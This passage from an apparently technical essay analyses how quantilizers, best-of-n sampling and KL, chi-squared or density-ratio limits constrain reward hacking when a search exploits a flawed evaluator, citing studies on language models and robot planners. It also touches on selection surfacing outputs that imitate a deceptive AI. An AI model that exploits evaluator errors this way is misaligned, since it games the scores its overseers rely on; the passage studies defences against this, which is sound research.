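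Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a deliberately flawed reward. In one, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, although the goal was to travel far and stay upright. The quantilizers learned by imitating only the top-scoring share of human demonstrations. The quantilizers beat maximizers on all three tasks because the maximizers found degenerate solutions, such as leaning forward and falling over.

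The strictest quantilizer, with f = 0.01, clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task with a theoretical guarantee. Carey points out that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, whereas a network trained on a few hundred demonstrations only approximates one.

### Best-of-n and its density ratio

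Best-of-n sampling can select an answer a only if a appears among the n draws from the prior q, which happens with probability at most n · q(a). The density ratio between best-of-n and the prior therefore never exceeds n, so the quantilizer's bound also applies here, and the average cost under best-of-n is at most n times the average cost under the prior.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities. Let F(a) be the chance that one draw scores no higher than a, and G(a) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers have the same score, then

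p(a) = F(a)ⁿ − G(a)ⁿ.

When each answer is rare, best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an answer at percentile u (written as a fraction from 0 to 1) by about n · uⁿ⁻¹. With n = 10, the best answer becomes ten times as likely, and an answer at the median becomes about one-fiftieth as likely.

The logarithm of that ratio is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. For the winning answer, ln u averages −1/n, so the KL divergence comes to

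ln n − (n − 1)/n.

The formula gives 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is an upper bound, though many papers have treated it as exact. If there are only two possible answers, equally likely, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the same answer is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, as is usual with long text.

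The reversed divergence is much larger, because best-of-n gives almost no probability to the low-ranked answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n, or about 94 nats for n = 100. The reversed divergence for a quantilizer is infinite.

| | Ceiling on the density ratio | Probability of the misjudged action | Expected true value |
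|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 1 | 0.01% | 0.49 |
| 0.5-quantilizer | 2 | 0.02% | 0.73 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 10 | 0.1% | 0.85 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 0.1% | 0.81 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 100 | 1% | −0.015 |
| Best of 100 | 100 | 1% | −0.015 |
| Best of 10,000 | 10,000 | 63% | −63 |

At a ceiling of 10, the two methods take the misjudged action equally often, but the quantilizer's ordinary actions are better on average. It spreads its choices evenly over the top tenth of actions, for an average percentile of 0.95, while best-of-10 averages 0.91 because its ten samples are sometimes all mediocre.

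If the designer limits KL divergence instead, best-of-n has the higher average percentile. A quantilizer with the same 1.4 nats has a fraction of about 0.25 and an average percentile of 0.88. The better method therefore depends on which quantity the designer has reason to limit.

### Coverage and the trouble with a large n

To choose n, a designer has to know how rare good answers are under the prior. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares a search with a better policy that the search is meant to match. It measures coverage by C, the density ratio of the better policy to the prior, averaged over the better policy's answers, so a high C means poor coverage. If the prior produces a correct answer one time in 20, and the better policy picks only among those correct answers, C is 20.

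Let ε be the evaluator's root-mean-square error on answers drawn from the prior. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the range of the scores, Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most about

C/n + √n · ε.

The first term is the risk that none of the n draws is good enough, which shrinks as n grows. The second is the risk of exploitation, which grows with n without limit. The two terms are equal when n is about (C/ε)^(2/3), where the shortfall is about (C ε²)^(1/3).

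No method can guarantee a shortfall much below √C · ε. Best-of-n's shortfall can be well above this floor, because it shrinks only as ε^(2/3). If the evaluator became 1,000 times more accurate, the floor would drop 1,000-fold but best-of-n's shortfall would drop only 100-fold. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of n closes this gap. The choice of n affects both how well best-of-n finds good answers and how much it limits the search, and a value that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

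However, a well-chosen n brings best-of-n close to the floor if the better policy's density ratio is moderate for *every* answer, not just on average. This holds when answers are either right or wrong, as in a mathematics test with a single final answer.

Their alternative, inference-time pessimism, separates the two jobs. It aims for the distribution

p(a) = q(a) · max(0, (s(a) − λ)/β),

where s(a) is the score, β sets how cautious the search is, and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the optimum under a chi-squared penalty. The algorithm has two stages:

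1. It draws N answers and finds the λ at which the weights max(0, (s(a) − λ)/β) average one over the sample.
2. It goes through a second set of N answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. It returns the first one accepted, or one more fresh draw if it accepts none.

With a suitable β, this method comes within a constant factor of the floor, and its guarantee does not get worse as N grows. It also needs fairly few draws, a number that grows roughly as R/β, where R is the range of the scores. Sampling from the optimum of the KL penalty in the same way can take e^(R/β) draws, which is about 22,000 for R/β = 10.

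Here the density ratio grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially. In the running example with β = 1, the misjudged action has a probability of 0.10%, and raising its score from 10 to 20 only doubles this. But the size of the score still matters, and no value of β does better than the prior in this example. At β = 1, the misjudged action's density ratio is about 10.5, nearly the same as under a 0.1-quantilizer, but the expected true value is 0.48, compared with 0.85 under the quantilizer. The ordinary actions all score between 0 and 1, so the method barely distinguishes between them when β is set to limit the probability of an action that scores 10.

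Huang and colleagues compared the two methods on test questions with known answers, using four reward models and up to 8,192 samples per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the prior, which is the small language model Phi-3-Mini. GSM8K consists of grade-school math problems, and the MMLU questions cover math and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, pessimism |
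|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 | +0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +14.3 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +25.4 | +24.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +16.2 | +21.1 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-n with 8,192 samples was less accurate on GSM8K than a single sample. With the better reward models, best-of-n did about as well as pessimism, and many of the differences were within the margin of error. The comparison also favored pessimism, because β was tuned for each case while n stayed at its maximum. A better evaluator therefore removed most of the problem in these tests. However, the answers in these tests are either right or wrong, and the theory predicts little advantage for pessimism in that setting.

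### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-n against this analysis, which Block coauthored. They observe that a well-tuned best-of-n mostly beat the pessimistic method in practice, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. They argue that the earlier theory used the wrong measure. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers, so the size of a "true" reward may have little meaning. Sriraman and Block instead use the win rate, the chance that the chosen answer is truly better than a random answer from the prior.

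Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The earlier negative result relied on rare answers whose true reward is far from their score. These answers have little effect on the win rate, because the worst an answer can do is lose its comparison.

The win rate is therefore a poor guide when a single answer can do great harm. In the running example, best-of-100 has a win rate of about 98% against the prior, even though its expected true value is already below zero. The win rate is a reasonable measure for a chatbot's everyday replies, but for an agent that could delete a database, it hides the outcomes that a prior is supposed to prevent.

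Sriraman and Block agree that too large an n still does damage. Their remedy is to penalize the search only for density ratios above a chosen level M, and heavily enough that exceeding M is never worthwhile. The optimal policy is then a quantilizer, which samples from the top 1/M of the prior. A program can approximate this by drawing N answers and returning a random one from the best N/M. With M = 10 and N = 1,000, it picks at random from the top 100. As N grows, the result approaches an exact 0.1-quantilizer, so extra samples make the selection more accurate without making it more extreme.

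LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as "more of a theoretical tool" than a practical design. For a single answer from a language model, this procedure is hardly more complicated than best-of-n. The designer still has to choose M, and the guarantee includes an error term proportional to M.

### Measurements and milder selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured best-of-n with up to 512 samples from a 3-billion-parameter language model, scored by the OASST reward model. They also tested a penalty for unfamiliar answers. To build it, they trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on the language model's typical answers to GSM8K training problems. The network's prediction error on a new answer indicates how much that answer differs from the typical ones, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the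 score. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Plain best-of-n got worse on all three tests, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it lost nearly all its accuracy. The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K but less of it on the harder tests. The work on uncertainty in tree search had proposed this kind of uncertainty penalty as the cautious option but had not tested it.

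The last row shows that on the two harder tests, it was better to ignore the reward model and pick the most typical-looking answer. This is good evidence for the first premise, that evaluators err less on what the prior favors. But some of the gain probably comes from formatting. In one example, the reward model's top choice among 1,000 answers was long, wrong and not in the required format. The penalty moved it down to 996th place. On another question, a short, correct and properly formatted answer rose from 976th place to first.

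Yu and colleagues consider inference-time pessimism too conservative because it limits departures from the prior even when the reward model is unlikely to overrate an unusual answer. Their own penalty depends on a predictor that reproduces the reward model's features accurately for familiar answers but poorly for unfamiliar ones. A larger predictor was more accurate but worse at selecting answers, since it also predicted the features of unfamiliar answers well. Replacing the reward model's features with those of a random network lowered accuracy at n = 512 from 81.0% to 74.9%.

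Another approach keeps best-of-n and tunes how strongly it selects. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions the expected true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. Despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", the theorem also allows true reward to rise forever. Having at most one turning point makes any peak easy to find. Their method, HedgeTune, looks for it using a sample of answers with both evaluator scores and true scores.

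HedgeTune can also tune two softer variants. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one with probability proportional to the exponential of its score times a constant. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of answers and keeps the top one. Without any training, it comes within 0.007 nats of the optimum under a KL penalty if the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Its density ratio never exceeds the average number of draws.

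Softer selection doesn't always help much. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that soft best-of-n helped only modestly in robot control. Tuning also fails when the errors that matter are too rare to appear in the tuning sample. In the running example, true value peaks at n = 9, but a tuning set of 1,000 actions would usually miss the misjudged action, and true value would then seem to keep rising with n.

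### Useful enough to be dangerous

Adam Jermyn's *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (2022) argues that quantilizers add little to the prior they start from. The natural way to build a quantilizer is to train a language model on human writing and prompt it to describe how a good and capable person would do the task. A single sample is about as safe as a person but only about as useful, so the system is very unlikely to take over the world and equally unlikely to solve a problem that no person could solve.

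Selecting from many samples makes the system more capable by finding outputs that are less likely under the prior. These outputs may imitate an unusually good biologist on their best day, but they may also imitate a person whose brilliant invention has terrible side effects, or a deceptive AI pretending to be a person. Jermyn therefore concludes that the quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful.

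One commenter replies that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than a system that optimizes without a prior, on tasks where the prior is safe and light filtering is enough. The commenter adds that quantilizers were never supposed to make a generative model safer, and considers the trade-off between filtering and safety a smaller problem than an unsafe prior.

Both sides are right, but about different tasks. If harmful outputs and real solutions score equally well, selection leaves them in the same ratio as under the prior, as with programs that pass an incomplete set of tests. If people solve a task one time in 100, harmful outputs that score well only have to be much rarer than that. If the prior solves it one time in a million, they must be much rarer still, which nobody could easily check. A quantilizer is therefore most credible for tasks that people already do reasonably well, where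 it makes good performance more consistent.

MIRI reports two of Taylor's arguments that bear on the objection. The first is that an agent looking for a merely good enough plan could satisfy its goal by building a maximizer, but a quantilizer would avoid this if its prior made such delegation a bizarre act. That condition was more plausible in 2015 than it is now, when people routinely hand work to AI systems and an imitation of them would too. The second is "targeted impact", in which the designer requires low impact only in a restricted domain and allows the quantilizer large effects elsewhere. Jermyn could not see how this avoids the trade-off, since it seemed to lead to the same algorithm.

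### Rare catastrophes

The bound multiplies the prior's average harm by 1/f, so a quantilizer can turn a remote risk into a serious one. If the prior causes a catastrophe once in a million decisions, a 0.001-quantilizer might cause one in every thousand.

This increase occurs in full only if catastrophic actions score in the top fraction, so selecting by score is most dangerous when those actions look successful. If the score is unrelated to whether an action is catastrophic, the risk stays the same as under the prior. If catastrophic actions score badly, selection removes them.

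The best fraction f depends on k, the prior's average cost. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the worst-case true value is about 1 − f/2 − k/f, which is highest when f is √(2k). When k is 0.01, roughly as in the running example, the best f is about 0.14. If k were a hundred times smaller, the best f would be ten times smaller. If k is 0.5 or more, the worst-case value is highest with no search at all.

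Estimating k is difficult because the harms that matter most may never have occurred. If 1,000 samples from the prior contain no catastrophe, the designer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%, but a 0.1-quantilizer could raise that bound to about 3%. To be equally confident that a 0.001-quantilizer has a catastrophe rate below 1%, the designer would have to inspect about 300,000 samples and find no catastrophes. The evaluator can't inspect the samples, because its errors are the reason for the test.

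### The price of sampling

Selecting the top fraction f takes at least about 1/f samples per decision, so each halving of the fraction doubles the number of samples needed. A million samples allow only about 20 halvings. Jermyn doubts that sampling this way can compete with using the same computing power for a larger model. Some of this sampling is unavoidable for methods that can only sample and score. Sriraman and Block prove that such methods can need roughly M samples to match a policy with density ratios of up to M, even when the evaluator is perfect.

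Designers can do this extra computation once, during training, by teaching a second model to imitate the selected answers. A commenter on Jermyn's essay suggests this, and Carey's quantilizers worked in much the same way. But the limit on the density ratio then holds only as far as the imitation is accurate, and Carey's mixed results suggest that inaccuracy can matter.

Selecting after each block of text is another way to save samples. Beirami and colleagues report that it generally reaches a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many samples per selection. However, each block has its own ceiling, and the ceilings multiply over the length of the answer.

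### Cutting off the very top

If the worst errors have the highest scores, a quantilizer could also exclude the highest-scoring actions. In the running example, sampling from the top 10% without the top 0.1% removes the misjudged action and raises the expected true value from 0.85 to 0.95. Sampling from the top 1% with the same cut gives 0.99, whereas an ordinary 0.01-quantilizer has a negative expected true value.

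The optimality argument gives no reason to leave out the top-ranked actions, because it assumes that any action could be the costly one. Leaving them out lowers the average score and slightly raises the density ratio of every remaining action. In the worst case, the costly action ranks just below the cut, so the designer loses the highest-scoring actions and gains no protection.

Real evaluators do not make the worst possible errors. If their errors have heavier tails than the true values, an extremely high score suggests a large error. A designer who knew both distributions could calculate the best percentile and always choose the action there, without randomizing. But small mistakes about the tails, where data are scarcest, can change that percentile a great deal.

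The cutoff also has to be in the right place. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, so the overrated answers probably fill a broad band near the top, and leaving out the top 0.1% would not remove them. No cutoff can separate a correct program from a wrong one that passes the same tests. On a task that the prior rarely solves, the correct solutions may be in the top 0.1%, and the cutoff would discard them along with the errors.

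## Which measure of distance limits the damage

Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling cap the density ratio, which is how many times more probable an action is under the search than under the prior, whereas RLHF penalizes KL divergence. Both methods keep a search near the prior, as the second premise requires, but a search with very small KL divergence from the prior can still make one action thousands of times more probable. Which limit protects a system depends on what its designer knows about the evaluator's errors.

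### A rare action costs few nats

Suppose the prior takes some action once in a million decisions. Search raises its probability to 1% and leaves the other actions in the same proportions to one another. The action's density ratio is 10,000, but the KL divergence is only

0.01 · ln 10,000 + 0.99 · ln 0.99 ≈ 0.082 nats.

Best-of-two sampling, which keeps the better of two samples, never more than doubles an action's probability. Yet its KL divergence from the prior is about 0.19 nats, more than twice that of the search that promotes the rare action. The order reverses under the chi-squared divergence, which is about 100 for the search that promotes the rare action and one third for best-of-two.

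An action that search takes 1% of the time adds only 1% of its log ratio to the KL divergence, however rare the action was under the prior. The table gives the highest probability a single action can reach under each of three limits.

| Limit on the search | Prior probability of one in a million | Prior probability of one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 1 nat | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 1 | 0.1% | 0.003% |
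| Density ratio of 10 | 0.001% | 0.000001% |

If an action becomes a thousand times rarer under the prior, the ratio cap cuts its permitted probability a thousandfold, the chi-squared limit cuts it about 32-fold, and the KL limit cuts it by less than half. A designer who relies on a KL limit is therefore assuming that the evaluator makes no enormous errors on rare actions.

### Heavy-tailed errors

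*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when limiting KL divergence from the prior fails to limit the damage. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, as it does for power laws. The paper's first theorem is that if scores under the prior are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target M and any limit on KL divergence, however small, some distribution within the limit has an average score above M.

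The proof builds such a distribution:

1. Choose a high threshold t.
2. Scale up the probability of everything that scores above t, evenly, until it totals c/t for some constant c.
3. Scale down everything else to make room.

The promoted actions score more than t and appear with probability c/t, so they add roughly c or more to the average score. The KL divergence from the prior is about (c/t) · ln(1/P), where P is the prior probability of scoring above t. If the scores have a heavy tail, ln(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as t rises, even though the gain stays at roughly c or more.

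Suppose the prior probability of scoring above t is 1/t³, and c is 10. With a threshold of 1,000, search has to raise the probability of exceeding it from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the prior. With a threshold of a million, search has to raise the probability from one in 10¹⁸ to 0.001%, which requires only 0.0003 nats and also adds at least 10 points to the expected score. If the tail were exponential, with P = e^(−t), adding the same 10 points would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

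The result carries over to language models because adding a token to a text always gives the same longer text, and the reward depends only on the finished answer. A policy that picks tokens one at a time can therefore produce any distribution over finished answers.

To find what happens to true value, Kwa and colleagues assume that it is light-tailed under the prior and that only the error is heavy-tailed. A second theorem then shows that a policy with a tiny KL divergence from the prior has almost the same average true value as the prior, so nearly all of its extra score is error. They call this "catastrophic Goodhart", which is a little strong for this case, since the policy is still about as good as the prior. Real damage is possible if true value has a heavy *lower* tail, as it might if the rare actions include disasters, because a small KL divergence then no longer keeps average true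 value near the prior's.

The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training might not find them. When scores are heavy-tailed, the exponential formula for the best KL-penalized policy doesn't apply because its normalizing sum is infinite, so the result depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence both grow, which could still raise true value. They are more worried about training methods that adjust the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. With the divergence held there, a policy that has found an exploit can raise its score more by making the exploit more extreme than by improving its ordinary answers.

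### Light tails are not enough either

The KL penalty works well if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value. The optimal policy weights each answer by exp(score/β). Because the score is true value plus error, this weight is the product of exp(true value/β) and exp(error/β). When true value and error are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of true value, so the policy achieves the same average true value as it would with a perfect evaluator and the same β. As β falls toward zero, this average rises without limit if the prior's true values have no upper bound.

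Independence is a demanding assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normal or zero, and averages zero at every level of true value, yet hard selection stops helping. True values follow a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error at all. Almost all the top scores then go to ordinary answers with lucky errors. (They put the limiting true value at 0. By my own rule of arithmetic it should be 1, since among the ordinary answers the better ones need less luck, but in either case it stops rising.)

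A quantilizer samples from the answers that score above a threshold, which rises as its fraction shrinks. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected answers falls back to the prior's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than every exponential, the average true value rises without limit instead. A cap on the density ratio bounds the harm, but very high scores may still reveal little about true value.

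To find out which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for the smaller model on random tokens and for Starling on the chat model's texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

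Sampling provides little information about events rarer than one in 16,000, so the study also included a direct search for token sequences with high rewards. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02 points. A KL penalty would therefore strongly discourage this particular exploit. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, and it measured the tail of the scores, which is only indirect evidence about the tail of the errors.

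If reward models are mostly light-tailed, heavy tails cannot explain why true quality fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and true value are dependent in those experiments, because the features that earn an undeserved score also make an answer worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of RLHF so far.

A developer can remove heavy tails from the reward by clipping it, but the clipped reward is less accurate when the true stakes are also heavy-tailed. For example, if a stock-trading agent's reward had a ceiling and a floor, the agent would have no incentive to increase gains past the ceiling or limit losses past the floor.

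### Between KL and the largest ratio

KL divergence and the cap on the density ratio are the two ends of one family of measures. The Rényi divergence of order α is

(1/(α − 1)) · ln Σ q(a) w(a)^α,

and it never decreases as α grows. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals ln(1 + χ²) at order 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows without limit. For the one-in-a-million action that search raises to 1%, these three values are 0.08, 4.6 and 9.2.

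In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that limiting a Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the average reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, whereas limiting KL divergence does not. They also trained language models on artificially heavy-tailed rewards. Under the KL penalty, true reward rose and then fell, while higher-order penalties kept true reward closer to the reward used in training. The experiment supports the theory, but because they added the heavy tails deliberately, it does not show how often the problem occurs with real reward models.

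### A bound from the spread of the error

The case for chi-squared divergence rests on a short calculation. Call the rise in average score the promised gain, and the rise in average true value the true gain. The difference between them is the rise in average error, which is

Σ q(a) (w(a) − 1) e(a).

The factor w(a) − 1 averages zero under the prior, so subtracting the average error ē from every e(a) changes nothing:

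Σ q(a) (w(a) − 1) (e(a) − ē).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an average of products is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. The root-mean-square of w(a) − 1 is √χ², and that of e(a) − ē is the standard deviation of the error under the prior, σ. Therefore

|promised gain − true gain| ≤ σ · √χ².

Bakshi and Bose prove this version in their study of robot planners. An older form, which *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) also uses, has √(1 + χ²) and the root-mean-square error in place of √χ² and σ. The newer form is tighter because it falls to zero when the search does not move away from the prior, and because it excludes any error that all actions share, which could not change the choice between them.

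In the running example, the error is 110 on one action in 10,000 and zero elsewhere, so σ is about 1.1. The mild search that raises the misjudged action's probability to 1% has a chi-squared divergence of 0.98, so the bound is 1.09. The actual gap is also 1.09, because the bound is exact whenever the error rises in proportion to the extra weight that search gives an action.

For the 0.5-quantilizer, the bound is about 1.1 and the actual gap is 0.011. The quantilizer has moved a lot of probability, but nearly all of it between ordinary actions. The quantilizer's own bound, which relies on the cap and on the small average error, is exact here. Each bound uses a different fact about the errors:

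| What the designer knows about the error under the prior | Measure to limit | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| It is never negative, and its average is k | Largest density ratio, W | Average error after search is at most W · k |
| Its standard deviation is σ | Chi-squared | Promised and true gain differ by at most σ · √χ² |
| It is normally distributed with standard deviation σ | KL | Promised and true gain differ by at most σ · √(2 KL) |

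For the one-in-a-million action that search chooses 1% of the time, the chi-squared bound is 10σ and the KL bound is 0.4σ. The chi-squared bound assumes the designer knows only σ. All of the error could then sit on that one action, where it would be 1,000σ, and 1% of that is 10σ. The KL bound assumes normally distributed errors, which exceed 5σ less than once in a million times, so the action would probably contribute less than 0.05σ. The KL limit is enough if large errors are at least as rare as in a normal distribution, but the designer has the least data on those errors.

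The chi-squared bound holds only if σ is finite, which rules out the power laws with the heaviest tails. A designer also has to estimate σ, and the estimate will be far too low if the sample from the prior misses a rare action that the evaluator misjudges.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, address this problem for language models that judge other models' outputs. They prove an upper bound on the shortfall from optimizing a corrected judge. The bound is proportional to the variance of the judge's remaining error times a density ratio, both relative to the distribution that supplied the expert labels. The density ratio is large if training might favor outputs that the labels hardly cover. Their remedy, envelope sampling, weights each output by the highest probability that any plausible optimized model would assign it. In practice, the outputs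 come from a model already optimized against the flawed judge, with extra weight on its rarer outputs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues analyze a simple case with one good output and K bad ones that the judge overrates. If there are 100 bad outputs with a combined prior probability of 0.1%, labeling about 1,500 samples from the envelope is enough to find them all with 95% confidence. By their formula, even 70,000 labeled samples from the prior would probably miss some, and hard optimization would then concentrate on those. In experiments with clinical notes and with sycophancy, correcting the judge on envelope samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it on samples from the original model did not. The method assumes that the true reward is within a set distance of the judge's, and they admit that a developer usually can't check this.

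### Chi-squared regularization and its price

If σ · √χ² bounds what a search can lose to error, the obvious penalty is one on chi-squared. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, make this argument for training, before the work on inference-time pessimism applied the same penalty to sampling. The objective is

Σ p(a) s(a) − (β/2) · χ²(p‖q).

If scores span a range R, each action's density ratio at the optimum is at most 1 + R/β, but under a KL penalty of the same weight it can reach e^(R/β).

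An example with four actions and an evaluator trained on n comparisons illustrates the difference. The prior gives probability 1/2 to a safe action worth 0.5, and 1/(2n) to each of two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The fourth action is common and worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare action appears in the comparisons, in which case the evaluator may confuse the two.

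Suppose it does, and n is 1,000. A weak KL penalty makes the overrated action too likely, and a strong one leaves too much probability on the common worthless action. Even with the best β for the KL penalty, about 0.14, the policy takes a worthless action about 6% of the time. A chi-squared penalty with a β of 0.1 reduces this to about 0.35%. Huang and colleagues also construct a harder case, in which no KL weight gives a comparable guarantee.

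The training method χPO makes a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β times the logarithm of an answer's density ratio as the answer's reward. χPO adds the ratio itself to the logarithm, so a large ratio requires a much larger reward than in DPO. χPO keeps the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to exactly zero, where the method's conversion between probabilities and rewards fails.

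The comparison of the two methods used summaries of Reddit posts, a 1-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o as the judge. Each figure is a win rate against a fixed baseline.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

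At the usual DPO setting, in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error. χPO's advantage is that a bad setting does far less harm. This is partly because the same β is a stronger penalty in χPO, which ended up much closer to the original model in KL divergence as well.

The chi-squared penalty restricts good rare actions as strictly as bad ones. Suppose an action with a prior probability of one in a million scores 1, every other action scores 0, and β is 0.05. The KL penalty allows the policy to take this action 99.8% of the time. The chi-squared penalty allows a density ratio of only 21, or a probability of 0.002%. This prevents nearly all of the loss if the score is wrong, but also nearly all of the improvement if it is right. Under this penalty, a model could not learn to solve problems it almost never solves at first unless β were very small.

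Huang and colleagues express the trade-off with the same C (high when coverage is poor) and ε (evaluator error) as in the analysis of best-of-n. Apart from constants, the shortfall is at most

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

The second term is the improvement lost to the penalty, and the third is the loss to exploitation. They balance when β is ε/√C, but a developer rarely knows C. Setting β in proportion to ε alone still works, with a weaker guarantee of about C · ε. For a better policy with a C of 100, that guarantee is ten times worse than the one from balancing the terms.

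### Search in a robot planner

Bakshi and Bose tested these ideas with the planner described earlier, on the drawer task and on other simulated tasks. These included making a robot run (HalfCheetah) or hop (Hopper) and making a robot arm slide a plate or open a window. The planner looks 20 steps ahead and weights its 256 noisy plans in proportion to exp(score/λ). It executes only the first action of their weighted average, then plans again. λ is 3 for gentle search and 0.01 for hard search. In the main experiments the planner could simulate the physics exactly, so if it did worse than it would have with a perfect scorer, the learned scorer was the cause.

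The scorers learned from comparisons between pairs of recorded movements. For the running and hopping tasks, crowd workers had labeled 2,000 pairs and matched the true ranking on 73% of the running pairs and 64% of the hopping pairs. For the arm, a simulated teacher labeled up to 2,000 pairs and matched the true ranking on 86 to 88% of them. The two authors also labeled drawer pairs by eye, without knowing the true returns. They called 18% and 13% of the pairs ties and were right on almost 98% of the rest.

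The table gives the true return, and for the arm the number of successful runs.

| | Cloned policy | Perfect scorer, hard search | Learned scorer, gentle search | Learned scorer, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 412 | 980 | 480 | 262 |
| Hopper | 502 | 396 | 468 | 356 |
| Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 707 (18/20) | 504 (11/20) |
| Drawer, 300 human labels | 898 (10/10) | 1,090 (10/10) | 851 (20/20) | 216 (0/20) |
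| Plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 (10/10) | 1,139 (10/10) | 950 (20/20) | 436 (15/20) |

With human labels, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs at every λ of 0.1 or below, and combining both authors' labels did not help. Hopper is a partial exception because hard search hurt performance there even with a perfect scorer. The hopper often fell over after the 20 steps that each plan covered.

The main result did not change when either the exact simulator was replaced with a learned one or the scorer's input was replaced with camera images. The image scorer ranked held-out pairs about as well as the original, and hard search with it opened the drawer in 1 of 10 runs.

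Using a verifier to pick the best of N noisy actions also failed when the verifier was trained on 500 synthetic pairs. A single noisy action scored 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task, while the best of 16 scored only 530 and 375. On the plate task, scores had begun to fall by N = 4. With 2,000 training pairs, selection beat a single noisy action at every N.

### When a planner can promise a gain

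Bakshi and Bose turn the bound into a rule for when to search. Treat the 256 proposals as the prior, with equal probabilities. If the designer knows only that the spread of the error is at most σ, the gain that a search can guarantee is

promised gain − σ · √χ².

By the same inequality, the promised gain is at most the spread of the scores times √χ². So if σ is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no search can guarantee a gain, and weighting all proposals equally is safest. If σ is smaller, chi-squared weights give the best guarantee, with λ set so that λ · √χ² = σ. The planner can check this condition from its own weights.

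Once true return is rescaled to the scorer's units, guaranteeing some gain requires the score to correlate positively with true return across the proposals. A positive correlation alone justifies only a gentle search. Putting all the weight on the best of 256 proposals gives a √χ² of about 16, but if the scores are normally distributed, the best score is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A guaranteed gain then requires a correlation of about 0.98.

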